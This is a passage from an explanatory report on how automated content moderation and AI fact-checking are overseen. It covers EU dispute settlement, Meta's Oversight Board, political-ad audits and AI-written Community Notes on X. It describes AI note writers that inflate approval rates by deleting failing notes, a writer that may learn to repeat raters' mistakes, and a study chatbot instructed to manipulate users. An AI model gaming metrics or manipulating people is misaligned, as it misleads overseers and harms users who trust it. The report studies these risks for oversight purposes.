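The 59% also depends heavily on who complained. Nearly half the reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that platforms had left up, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 70% of them. Without these cases, the rate falls to 48%. More than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes came from three organisations that campaign against or monitor hatred, and these groups naturally sent in posts they thought broke the rules. Like any appeal figure, the rate is a biased estimate of how often platforms are wrong.

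The Centre mostly sided with the platforms on misinformation, the category closest to influence operations. It upheld 214 of 310 decisions to leave a post up and all 12 decisions to remove one. Twelve cases are too few to show that platforms rarely remove legitimate posts as misinformation, especially because platforms failed to supply the content in most disputes about removals.

### Why the process fails for suspended accounts

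More than 5,000 of the eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts. Over 4,600 of these involved Facebook or Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile text. Without the content, the Centre ruled for the user, who often remained suspended. The Centre receives messages every week from people frustrated by this.

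More cooperation alone would not solve the problem for accounts flagged by a coordination detector. In a suspension case, the Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. This makes sense if the platform suspended someone for a threat, but the party volunteer's last post might be a link to a candidate's leaflet, which breaks no rule. The Centre would also need the evidence about the other accounts.

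The Centre also took an average of 65 days to decide a case, too long to help anyone suspended in election week. Since March 2026 it has accepted disputes about demotion as well.

Platforms may not act even when the Centre rules against them. In March 2026 a media development organisation complained about a TikTok video that used AI to make a real newsreader appear to say false things about Russian missile attacks. The Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April. The Centre has made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaigning organisations, and it knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out.

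Hughes argues that non-binding decisions still matter because they make platforms reconsider and because they reveal patterns in platforms' mistakes. The evidence for the second claim is better. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of them about hate speech in Slovak, which suggests that moderation in that language has a serious weakness. Neither the user nor the public can tell how often platforms reconsider, because platforms rarely report back. Requiring platforms to say within a fixed time whether they have complied, and to give reasons if they haven't, would at least make refusals visible.

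### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board takes far fewer cases, but it can question Meta about the systems behind them. Meta funds the Board through a trust and treats its rulings on individual posts as binding, but not its wider recommendations.

In one of its cases, automation multiplied a human mistake. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have judged, and software automatically removes copies of any they found to break a rule. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and the software then removed it from many users' posts. Of those users, 215 appealed, and 98% of the appeals succeeded. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

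Each appeal reviewer could restore one post, but nobody connected the results to the bank entry that was causing the removals. A simple automatic rule in Meta's software, such as suspending any entry once 15 of its first 20 appeals succeeded, would almost certainly have taken this cartoon out of the bank long before the 215th appeal.

The Oversight Board also learned that after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza. This caught more violations but also removed many harmless posts. One was a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. Software removed it and then rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage. The Board overturned the removal.

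Meta has acted on several of the Board's recommendations. Users who appeal a hate speech removal can now explain that they were joking or condemning the hatred. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten of those users chose to add an explanation. Meta now also warns people before they publish something its software flags as possibly breaking a rule. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million posts triggered these warnings.

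These figures come from the Board's own account of its influence. They show that people used the new features, but not whether Meta made fewer mistakes. A better measure would be whether appeals with an explanation led to more correct decisions, as judged by reviewers who didn't know the original outcome. The Board is still asking Meta to be more open about "severe strikes", penalties that can quickly lead to journalists and activists losing their accounts.

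### An audit without the platform's permission

Researchers have tested automated enforcement of political ad rules especially closely, because platforms keep public archives of these ads. Facebook required political advertisers to declare their ads and show who paid for them, and used mostly automated review to find undeclared ones. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) measured how well this worked between July 2020 and February 2021, a period that included the US presidential election.

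Facebook's data service for researchers returned only ads already known to be political, so researchers could not use it to find political ads that Facebook had missed. Instead, they used the public website of Facebook's Ad Library to collect, once a day, all active ads from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad. They recorded 33.8 million ads and checked each one again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had marked it as political.

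In that time, Facebook had flagged 72,678 ads as undeclared political ads. To check these decisions, three researchers applied Facebook's definition of a political ad to a random sample of 300 flagged ads from the United States. They agreed that 55% were not political. Many of these were for ordinary products, and others concerned COVID-19 or health.

To count the ads that Facebook missed, the team looked only at pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties and similar bodies, which had to declare everything they ran. Those pages ran 116,963 ads that they did not declare and Facebook did not detect. If the US error rate holds everywhere, Facebook correctly detected about 32,487 ads, and

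precision = 32,487 / 72,678 ≈ 0.45

recall = 32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963) ≈ 0.22.

Both figures probably overstate how well Facebook detected political ads. The three researchers could not agree on 23% of the sampled ads, and the precision figure counts all of those as correct detections. They agreed that only 22% were political, so the true precision could be between 22% and 45%. The recall figure includes correct detections on every kind of page but counts missed ads only on clearly political pages. On those pages, Facebook caught 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9%.

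However, the researchers could not see ads that Facebook blocked before they ran. Facebook claimed it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the election because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. If most of those were political, the system as a whole worked much better than its second stage. The researchers also missed about a quarter of the ads that Facebook listed as political, many of them from advertisers with too many ads for the Ad Library's website to display in full.

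Le Pochat and colleagues concluded that enforcement was much worse outside the United States. Among ads from clearly political pages, less than 1% in the United States were neither declared by the advertiser nor detected by Facebook, compared with 30% to 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. But these rates depend on how many advertisers declare their ads voluntarily. Facebook detected 3.7% of undeclared ads from political pages in the United States and about 5% elsewhere. The lower American rate therefore seems to come from more honest or better-informed advertisers, not from better detection.

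Penalties did little to stop repeat offenders. The 75 pages with the most detections all continued to run ads afterwards. When Facebook temporarily banned political ads after the election, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

The US National Science Foundation and a Google programme that gives researchers cloud computing credits supported the study. Google competes with Facebook for advertising, but the team published its methods and shared its data, so others can check the results.

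Later work suggests the weakness persisted. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems missed 92.3% of undeclared political ads in the EU.

### The EU's political-ad bans

An EU regulation in force since October 2025 requires platforms to label political ads, archive them and disclose who paid for them and how they were targeted. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU instead. TikTok had banned them worldwide in 2019. A ban relies even more on detection than a labelling rule does, because honest advertisers stop submitting political ads and the others don't declare theirs.

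Political Capital (2025), a Hungarian research institute, found that the bans had removed most political ads but that some still ran on both platforms. The remaining ads could be hard for software to detect. In January 2026, candidates of Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, ran 181 Facebook ads that the institute considered political. Meta classified 19 of them as political and removed them, according to SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*.

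The best evidence from a full campaign comes from *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026), which covers Hungary's April 2026 election. Political Capital and the fact-checking organisation Lakmusz reported suspicious material to the platforms. Meta removed 73% of the 1,739 items that Political Capital reported, and 61% of the ads among them. It usually responded within a day, and within one or two hours on election day.

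Google removed none of the 15 ads it received and sent no written reply, although Meta had removed nearly identical ones. Political Capital also sent TikTok a list of 105 accounts that another group had identified as a coordinated network. TikTok found no violations but did not explain how it had checked. Coordination detectors make many mistakes, so TikTok may have been right, but nobody outside the company can verify its finding.

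Meta acted on 73% of the institute's reports, but that figure doesn't measure how much prohibited material it found on its own. The researchers also looked more closely at four Facebook pages, which together ran 662 ads aimed at a single constituency with about 76,000 registered voters. One page promoted a minor party for 50 consecutive days. Meta eventually classified all 121 of the page's ads as political and repeatedly removed individual ones, but it seems to have treated each new ad as a separate case. The party denied any link to the page, and the researchers never found out who ran it.

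Meta also treated identical ads differently. Ten ads for the same violent, AI-generated war video started on the same day with the same settings. Meta removed five within four days and left the other five running for more than two weeks. This is strong evidence of inconsistent enforcement, because neither the content nor the audience can explain the difference.

None of this shows that the ads changed votes. The campaign appeared to target the candidate of the opposition TISZA party, who won the seat. The ads' reach is a count of accounts, not voters, and relies on Meta's estimates of where people live.

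*EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that researchers in Cyprus found similar gaps before the country's parliamentary election in May 2026. They searched three platforms' ad libraries for the names of parties and 753 candidates, and found at least 2,457 political ads on Meta's platforms, 887 on TikTok and 15 on Google. Meta had removed fewer than 1% of those ads on its platforms while they were active. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations.

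The researchers attribute Google's low figure to its identity checks, which apply to an advertiser's whole account. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political but did not check whether the buyer was a candidate. Matching advertisers against the official list of candidates would be a simple improvement that requires no judgment about what an ad means, but it would not catch anonymous pages like those in Hungary.

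The platforms acted much faster once the researchers contacted them directly. Meta issued 687 takedown notices in the 30 hours after meeting the team, and TikTok removed 631 ads within five days of its meeting. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System*, published by the group that ran the study, also found that direct contact worked better than the ordinary reporting channels. So the companies could remove the ads once somebody had found them. Two researchers each spent about a month on the work, relying on EU grants, university salaries and unpaid time. They took no money from platforms.

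Neither Voltsichina and colleagues nor Carolan reports how many legitimate ads the platforms removed by mistake. That matters because more than half of Facebook's detections in the 2022 audit were wrong. A fair test would measure both the ads wrongly flagged and the ads missed, as Le Pochat and colleagues did.

### What researchers are allowed to see

The bans also made outside checks harder. Google removed its archive of political ads in the EU and deletes ads once they end, according to Liberties, a European civil liberties group that monitored the Hungarian campaign. Liberties' count of missed ads may therefore be too low. Meta's library shows whether an ad now carries a political label but not when Meta added it, so researchers can't reliably measure how fast Meta detects political ads. The library also often doesn't distinguish ads that Meta removed from ads that finished running.

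Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get more data. The first covers data that is already public, such as posts and share counts. Researchers apply to the platform and must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They don't have to work at a university, so civil society groups can qualify.

The second route covers internal data and has been open since 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for many of the largest platforms. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The data could include samples of flagged accounts and their scores, which outsiders would need to measure a coordination detector's precision. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if disclosure would expose trade secrets or seriously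 weaken its security, and a platform that wants to keep its thresholds secret would probably do so. No published study seems to have used this route yet to test a coordination detector.

Researchers have had difficulty getting even public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their application procedures so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data.

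The Commission went further against X in December 2025, fining it €120 million, partly for blocking research. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping its pages, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The Commission also found that X's advertising archive left out basic facts such as what an ad was about and who had paid for it. These gaps prevent studies like the one Le Pochat and colleagues did on Facebook. Researchers studying the Cypriot election five months later could not get the data they needed from X, so they could not determine how many political ads it showed to voters there.

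## Can a crowd of human raters oversee corrections written by AI?

X withholds much of its data from researchers but shares data from Community Notes, its programme of user-written corrections. Since September 2025, AI systems have also written some of the notes, but people still decide which ones the public sees. Outsiders can therefore study how people oversee an automated defence in daily use.

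Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers, called contributors, propose short notes with sources. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and a note that passes appears under the post for everyone. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the programme's own staff, cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. A wrong note could therefore greatly reduce the spread of an accurate post.

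### How the bridging algorithm decides

In a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could approve whatever notes suited it. The bridging algorithm instead estimates how well a note does after allowing for raters' viewpoints. It codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

*r*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is higher for more generous raters, and *i*ₙ, the note's intercept, is higher for notes that people like regardless of their viewpoint. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of the scale and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

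The algorithm picks all these numbers together so that the predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible, without any data on which side each rater is on. The scale therefore reflects whatever divides raters most. In practice, this is close to the political left and right, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

X shows a note if the note's intercept passes a threshold, which is 0.40 in the basic version of X's published rules. Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning ones a factor of +1. Ninety left-leaning and ten right-leaning people rate two notes as either helpful or not helpful.

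| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | All raters | Note's factor | Note's intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82% | −0.40 | 0.20 | Not shown |
| Note B | 72 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 79% | −0.05 | 0.45 | Shown |

Note A has more votes but fails because its support comes almost entirely from one side. The calculation doesn't take into account whether either note is true, so Note A could be an accurate correction that right-leaning raters didn't like.

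The real algorithm also pulls every intercept towards zero, with the same strength however many ratings the note has. In a simplified version, a note with *m* ratings keeps *m*/(*m* + λ) of its intercept, where λ is the strength of the pull. If λ were 1, an intercept of 0.45 would shrink to about 0.38 after five ratings, too low for the note to appear, and to about 0.41 after ten, just high enough. Miller and colleagues say that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear and about five to be rejected.

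### How an AI becomes a writer

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can connect an AI writer to the programme through an X account that isn't already a contributor. The AI first writes practice notes, and software checks the latest 50 for broken links, abuse and opinion. Once admitted, it has a daily note limit based on its "hit rate", roughly the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. If raters reject eight of its last ten decided notes, the limit drops to two.

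AI writers can propose notes but not rate them, and raters see a label on notes written by AI. No AI note appears under a post until people have approved it, so there is a human in the loop in the strict sense. The raters have different politics, and because they are volunteers, no manager can give them a quota or tell them how to vote.

### What raters think of AI notes

Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system skipped 29% of the posts it retrieved because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 7% because it had too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

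Raters in the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.79 on the scale from 0 to 1, and AI notes about 0.10 more. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into left, centre and right and allowed for differences between individual notes and raters, the AI notes led by about 0.10 in the centre and on the left, but by only 0.01 on the right. In their main model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, the lead disappears at about 0.55 on the right and 1.0 on the left. Strongly right-leaning raters may therefore have preferred the human notes, although this depends on the shape of curve that Li and Bakker chose to fit.

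The difference was also modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two notes got the same rating in 71% of these comparisons, and the AI note got the higher rating in 54% of the rest.

X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, even though the AI notes had better ratings. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. Among the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

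To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. Slightly more of them also passed the threshold, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The timing explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show that the AI would have matched people if it had started at the same time. Nearly half of the posts with AI notes also had no human note, and fewer contributors may have been interested in those posts.

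### Why another count shows the opposite

Purnell (2026) counted all Community Notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 and found that X showed AI notes twice as often as human ones. He wrote the study, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets.

| | Li and Bakker | Purnell |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614 from one system | 31,464 from 24 accounts |
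| Human notes | 1,332 on the same posts | 392,451 on any post |
| AI notes shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The two counts differ mainly in which human notes they include. Purnell's includes notes on posts that hardly anyone saw, many warnings about cryptocurrency scams, and notes arguing that a post was *not* misleading, which AI writers can't submit. Li and Bakker's includes only human notes on posts that other users had flagged and an AI had judged worth correcting. On those posts, the human success rate doubles to 18.0%, the same as Purnell's figure for AI.

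Much of the AI advantage in Purnell's count therefore probably comes from which posts the notes were written for rather than how well they were written. Results also varied widely between AI writers. The busiest account in Purnell's data had 23.5% of its notes shown, while two others did worse than the average human writer when counting only notes on which raters had reached a decision.

Purnell also reports that raters approved 89% of the AI notes they decided on, compared with 69% of the human ones. This measure is easy to inflate because it leaves out undecided notes. A writer that deletes its notes as soon as the first ratings look bad will have few rejections on record, even if its notes haven't improved. X's own AI writer now does this, checking the ratings every minute and able to delete a note after only three. Miller and colleagues count deletions as failures alongside rejections,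 and anyone comparing writers should do the same.

### Notes that never get a decision

In Purnell's data, 72% of AI notes and 80% of human notes were still waiting for a decision. Of the 22,499 undecided AI notes, he classed 7,040 as short of ratings. A filter held back the others because their support came too heavily from one side. More raters would help the first group, but the second would also need support from raters with a different viewpoint.

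Purnell estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 notes would pass if enough people rated them, which would more than double the number of AI notes shown. That assumes these notes would do as well as the ones people chose to rate. But contributors may have skipped many of them because they saw nothing to correct. When raters marked AI notes as unhelpful, their most common complaint was that the post didn't need a note. In one of Purnell's examples, an AI correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke.

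Undecided notes can also do harm, because contributors can see them and take screenshots. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes a video from the US news channel MSNBC that showed a large "No Kings" protest in Boston in October 2025. An AI writer proposed a note that falsely claimed the video was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, Senator Ted Cruz used it in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer eventually corrected itself.

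The rating system worked as designed in this case, since the note never appeared under the post. Raters also stopped notes by an AI whose information seemed not to include Donald Trump's return to the presidency. But approval controls only what X displays, and a draft that looks official can mislead people before anyone has rated it. X could reduce this risk by printing "unrated draft" across the note, so the warning would appear in any screenshot.

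### When people revise the machine's draft

In February 2026 X added collaborative notes, which give people more influence over the text. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate it and can suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts up to early May, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

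Feedback improved the notes. On average, the last version scored higher than the first, and notes with more revisions gained more. But an AI also decides which suggestions to accept. It used 38% of criticisms of a note's sources and 31% of suggestions about wording, but only 4% of objections to AI writing notes at all. This filtering makes some sense, because nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing anyone could verify. Still, if the AI ignores a contributor's suggestion, their only recourse is to give the note a low rating.

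Raters found only 1.8% of collaborative notes helpful enough to appear, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts each version of a collaborative note separately, and one post can have several. But even if every successful version belonged to a different post, only about 3% of posts would have shown a collaborative note.

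The main problem seems to be a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, too few for most of these notes to appear, while the median AI note had 12 and the median human note had 23. Only 41% of those who rated the first version came back for the second, so a note lost many of its raters each time it was revised. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, using people who rated both to estimate how everyone else's ratings would change.

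The participants had also rated far more notes and were more politically polarised than other raters, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes themselves. Asking people to do more than click a button seems to produce closer oversight, but by a smaller and less typical group.

For all their problems, collaborative notes reach posts that others ignore. About three-quarters of the posts that had one had no other note.

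### Who writes the notes?

The number of AI notes grew quickly. In November 2025, CJR reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown each day. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator described the accounts as anonymous bots and said that power over the programme was passing to a handful of hobbyists and researchers.

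Miller and colleagues have since disclosed that the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI develops Grok, and its staff also run Community Notes. The Community Writer uses several accounts and wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Miller and colleagues don't say whether these accounts are among Indicator's eight, but some very probably are, because each set of accounts wrote about half of all visible notes within a few weeks of the other. SpaceXAI has published the writer's code, its prompts and a list of its accounts. Operators of other AI writers don't have to identify themselves publicly.

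The disclosure replaces one concern with another, which is that the company running the rating system now also writes most of the notes that pass it. The company says its writer has no special access and follows the same rules as other writers. The public code makes this easier to check, but as with Grok's own prompts, outsiders can't confirm that the published version is the one running.

SpaceXAI or another large operator could favour one party without writing false notes. Suppose an AI writer drafts corrections for 80% of one party's misleading posts and 40% of the other's, and raters approve half the drafts in both cases. The first party's misleading posts are then corrected twice as often, and every correction may be accurate. Raters see only the notes that were drafted, so they have no reason to object. A gap in the totals would not prove bias, because Republicans' posts already attracted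 more approved notes than Democrats' before AI writers arrived. An auditor would have to compare the posts the AI drafted notes for with the posts users had asked to have corrected.

The Community Writer also uses a model to drop posts that it predicts are unlikely to get an approved note, which can leave gaps in coverage without any political motive. In the largest group of posts that X offers to AI writers, the model drops 83%, including about a quarter of those on which people later wrote a successful note. Raters are unlikely to agree on a correction to a false claim that one side firmly believes, so the AI may never draft one. The bridging rule can therefore affect which notes are written as well as which are shown.

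Miller and colleagues present AI notes as an addition to human ones. They report that 42% of posts with an approved note had only AI notes, and that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But if the Community Writer still had the 52% share it had in June, other writers' notes would come to about 89% of the September 2025 total. Some of those are by other AI writers, so the number of human notes shown would have fallen by more than a tenth. People may have stopped writing because an AI had already written a note, moved to harder posts, or lost interest.

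### The argument against regulating it

Purnell uses his results to argue that the United States should not copy European rules on content moderation. In his view, the DSA lets officially approved arbiters decide what is accurate and gives governments a permanent way to put pressure on private speech. Community Notes, by contrast, relies on ordinary people who disagree with each other and on AI writers that developed without regulation. He wants Congress to keep shielding platforms from liability for users' posts and to override state AI laws that would burden small operators.

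The worry about official pressure is reasonable, and a ministry can't easily order a politically mixed crowd to find a note helpful. But Purnell's data can't show that the DSA produces worse corrections, because he compares AI notes with human notes, not an unregulated platform with a regulated one. X also has to follow the DSA in Europe, where it runs Community Notes.

Purnell's argument about small operators has another weakness. He says that nobody outside X can tell who runs the AI accounts, but later says that small operators, often individuals, run the most productive ones. By June 2026 the most productive writer belonged to a very large company. The transparency requirements he supports would be useful here, because X publishes its notes data by choice and everything outsiders know about the programme depends on X continuing to do so.

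### Does "helpful" mean accurate?

The four studies of AI notes described above measure the notes' quality mainly by raters' opinions. Raters often check sources and reject errors, so their approval is some evidence of accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97% of those examined were entirely accurate. But that result predates AI writers, and good sources on COVID-19 vaccines are easy to find.

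The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's study suggest that they preferred the AI notes for their sourcing and tone. Among people who found a note at least somewhat helpful, 58% said the AI notes had good sources, against 51% for human notes. Among those with criticisms, 15% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, against 22% for human notes. But critics called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% against 23%), and Purnell's platform-wide figures show almost no difference either. The AI notes were also longer and cited more links, which could persuade a rater who doesn't open the links.

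The AI's sources were somewhat more reliable by independent ratings of news sites, so its advantage on sourcing was at least partly real. But a note can cite a reliable site that doesn't support its claim. Li and Bakker's AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The question there is often whether an image is real, and influence operations can exploit that uncertainty.

Raters who usually disagree can still share a mistake. Both sides may believe a popular myth, misread the same statistic or lack the expertise to judge a medical claim. Agreement across parties is good evidence that a note isn't partisan, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate when both sides are equally ignorant of the subject. Automation bias could make this worse if raters trust a note because it is fluent and has several links.

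SpaceXAI's training methods may reinforce mistakes that raters tend to accept, much as Meta's models can inherit its reviewers' biases. The Community Writer learned from what raters found helpful in the past, and another model rejects drafts that raters are unlikely to approve. The Community Writer could therefore raise its approval rate by learning to repeat those mistakes.

People can also manipulate the ratings. An organised group could spend months rating notes, with half its accounts siding with the left and half with the right, until the algorithm placed the two halves on opposite sides. Both halves could then approve the same false note, and their agreement would look like consensus. This would be easiest on notes with few raters, and the median AI note in De and colleagues' study had only 12. A coordination detector could look for such groups, but it could also flag raters who weren't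 coordinating.

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers from organisations working in 41 countries. Most of them spoke before AI notes went live on X, so their comments are expectations. They saw AI as a way to write notes faster and find existing fact-checks, but feared it would invent sources and lack knowledge of local politics and languages. One fact-checker from Southeast Asia rarely saw any Community Notes.

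These fact-checkers wanted the crowd to handle simple cases, such as an old photograph presented as new, and professionals to investigate complex or harmful claims. They have an interest in keeping a role for professionals, because Meta has ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopted a version of Community Notes instead. But the AI writers depend on work like theirs. Li and Bakker's system cited the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, more than five times as often as people did. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checks, AI writers will have fewer to draw on.

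An independent check of accuracy would be cheap. Reviewers could draw 1,000 visible notes at random from X's public data and investigate each one without knowing who wrote it. If 3% were wrong, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. This would cost about $55,000, assuming an hour per note and the $55 hourly rate that Purnell uses for professional editors. Sampling AI and human notes separately would double the cost and show whether higher ratings mean fewer errors. The reviewers should also check some notes that never became visible, because a system can avoid publishing errors by publishing very little.

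### Should AI rate the notes too?

AI can write far more notes than volunteers can rate, so Purnell proposes that AI also help rate them. Several models, each representing a different political viewpoint, would learn from past human ratings. Their ratings would carry less weight than people's, be clearly labelled in the data and be regularly checked for bias. These AI ratings would mainly help bring promising notes to human raters sooner.

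Software already does part of this work on the writer's side. The Community Writer uses one model to predict whether raters will like a draft and another to delete notes that are starting to fail. This saves a lot of raters' effort, as its notes made up 52% of those shown in June but used only 22% of all ratings. People still make the final decision, but only about notes that software has already scored as likely to succeed.

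Letting AI raters vote would weaken the main safeguard, which is that people the operator doesn't control must agree. A company could tune both the AI that writes notes and the AIs that rate them, and so help its own notes, perhaps unintentionally. Models trained on the same past ratings would also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 notes are wrong and human raters stop 60 of them. An AI that catches 60% of errors independently of the humans would stop 24 of the remaining 40, but one that copies the humans' judgment might stop almost none.

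The political role-play could also be unreliable, judging by the one-sided personas in Civelli and colleagues' experiment. If the artificial conservatives are caricatures, their agreement with artificial liberals is weak evidence of what real conservatives would accept.

Using AI only to order the queue is safer, though a note that always sits at the bottom will never get the ten human ratings it needs. X could limit this by showing raters a random share of notes, however the AI ranks them. It could also run AI raters for several months without counting their votes, publish their ratings beside the human ones, and have independent fact-checkers examine the notes where the two differ. This would show whether the AI catches errors that people miss, before its votes have any effect on what the public reads.

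## What oversight is needed when the defence itself persuades?

People must approve an AI-written note on X before it appears under a post, but nobody approves the replies of a chatbot that argues someone out of a conspiracy theory, or the warnings of a browser tool that monitors a private chat. These defences change what people believe or do, so they can cause harm without removing a post or closing an account.

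Most of the checks described so far begin with a restriction, which the user can appeal. But if a bot talks someone out of a true belief, that person has no decision to appeal and probably never learns that anything went wrong. Complaints will reveal very few of these errors, so someone has to look for them.

### A warning that works without being noticed

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, their tool for spotting manipulation by chatbots, on 150 people in the United States. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 turns. At one point, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30 and counted how often they followed the manipulative advice.

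| Help that the group received | Manipulative advice followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Immediate warnings that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warnings that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings produced a statistically significant drop. In that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who had no help.

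The warnings did not make people more aware of the manipulation. Afterwards, people who had seen warnings reported no more manipulation than people who had seen none. Four in five participants across the study never flagged a manipulative message, although they had a button for it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a monitor adds a second layer of persuasion to the chatbot's, and that a supplier with other motives could use it to steer people. They consider independent auditing of the monitor a baseline requirement.

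The study measured an 18-point drop, but with 30 people per group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28 points. The researchers scripted the manipulation and placed a decision directly after it, and nobody had to pay for the hotel they chose. Each person used the tool only once, so the study can't show whether people start to ignore the warnings.

The tool also raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissible warnings, it alerted each participant about 13 times on average, including about four times when the script called for no manipulation. The researchers checked by hand a sample of turns with no scripted manipulation and found manipulation in only 2% of them, so most of those four alerts were probably mistakes. They report compliance only for the manipulative advice, and a tool that made people reject everything a chatbot suggested would score very well on that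 measure. The results therefore don't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

### Debunking before the facts are in

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and that the change lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated all but one as true. Many of the theories were old, though, so the AI could draw on years of published rebuttals.

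*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on recent events. The researchers recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the event in question: 472 within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both experiments, a debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a chat about an unrelated topic. A written list of the known facts had very little effect.

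The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had received the debunking were less inclined to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the second experiment, debunking made no difference to beliefs about an attack on a church a few weeks later, but it lowered general conspiracy beliefs by about 3 points.

Almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence than it does with old theories, and more often urged caution and recommended credible sources. An auditor could not have checked its conclusion against established facts, because there were hardly any. An auditor could still check whether the AI's confidence matched the evidence available that day and whether its answers made clear what was unknown, provided the operator had stored the conversation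 and the information supplied to the AI.

A fall in conspiracy belief is not always an improvement. One of the general beliefs in the follow-up was that governments conceal their role in harming their own citizens, and some governments have done so. A fair test of a debunking bot would include real conspiracies, such as Watergate, to see whether people still believe in them after the conversation.

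### Does disclosure weaken the effect?

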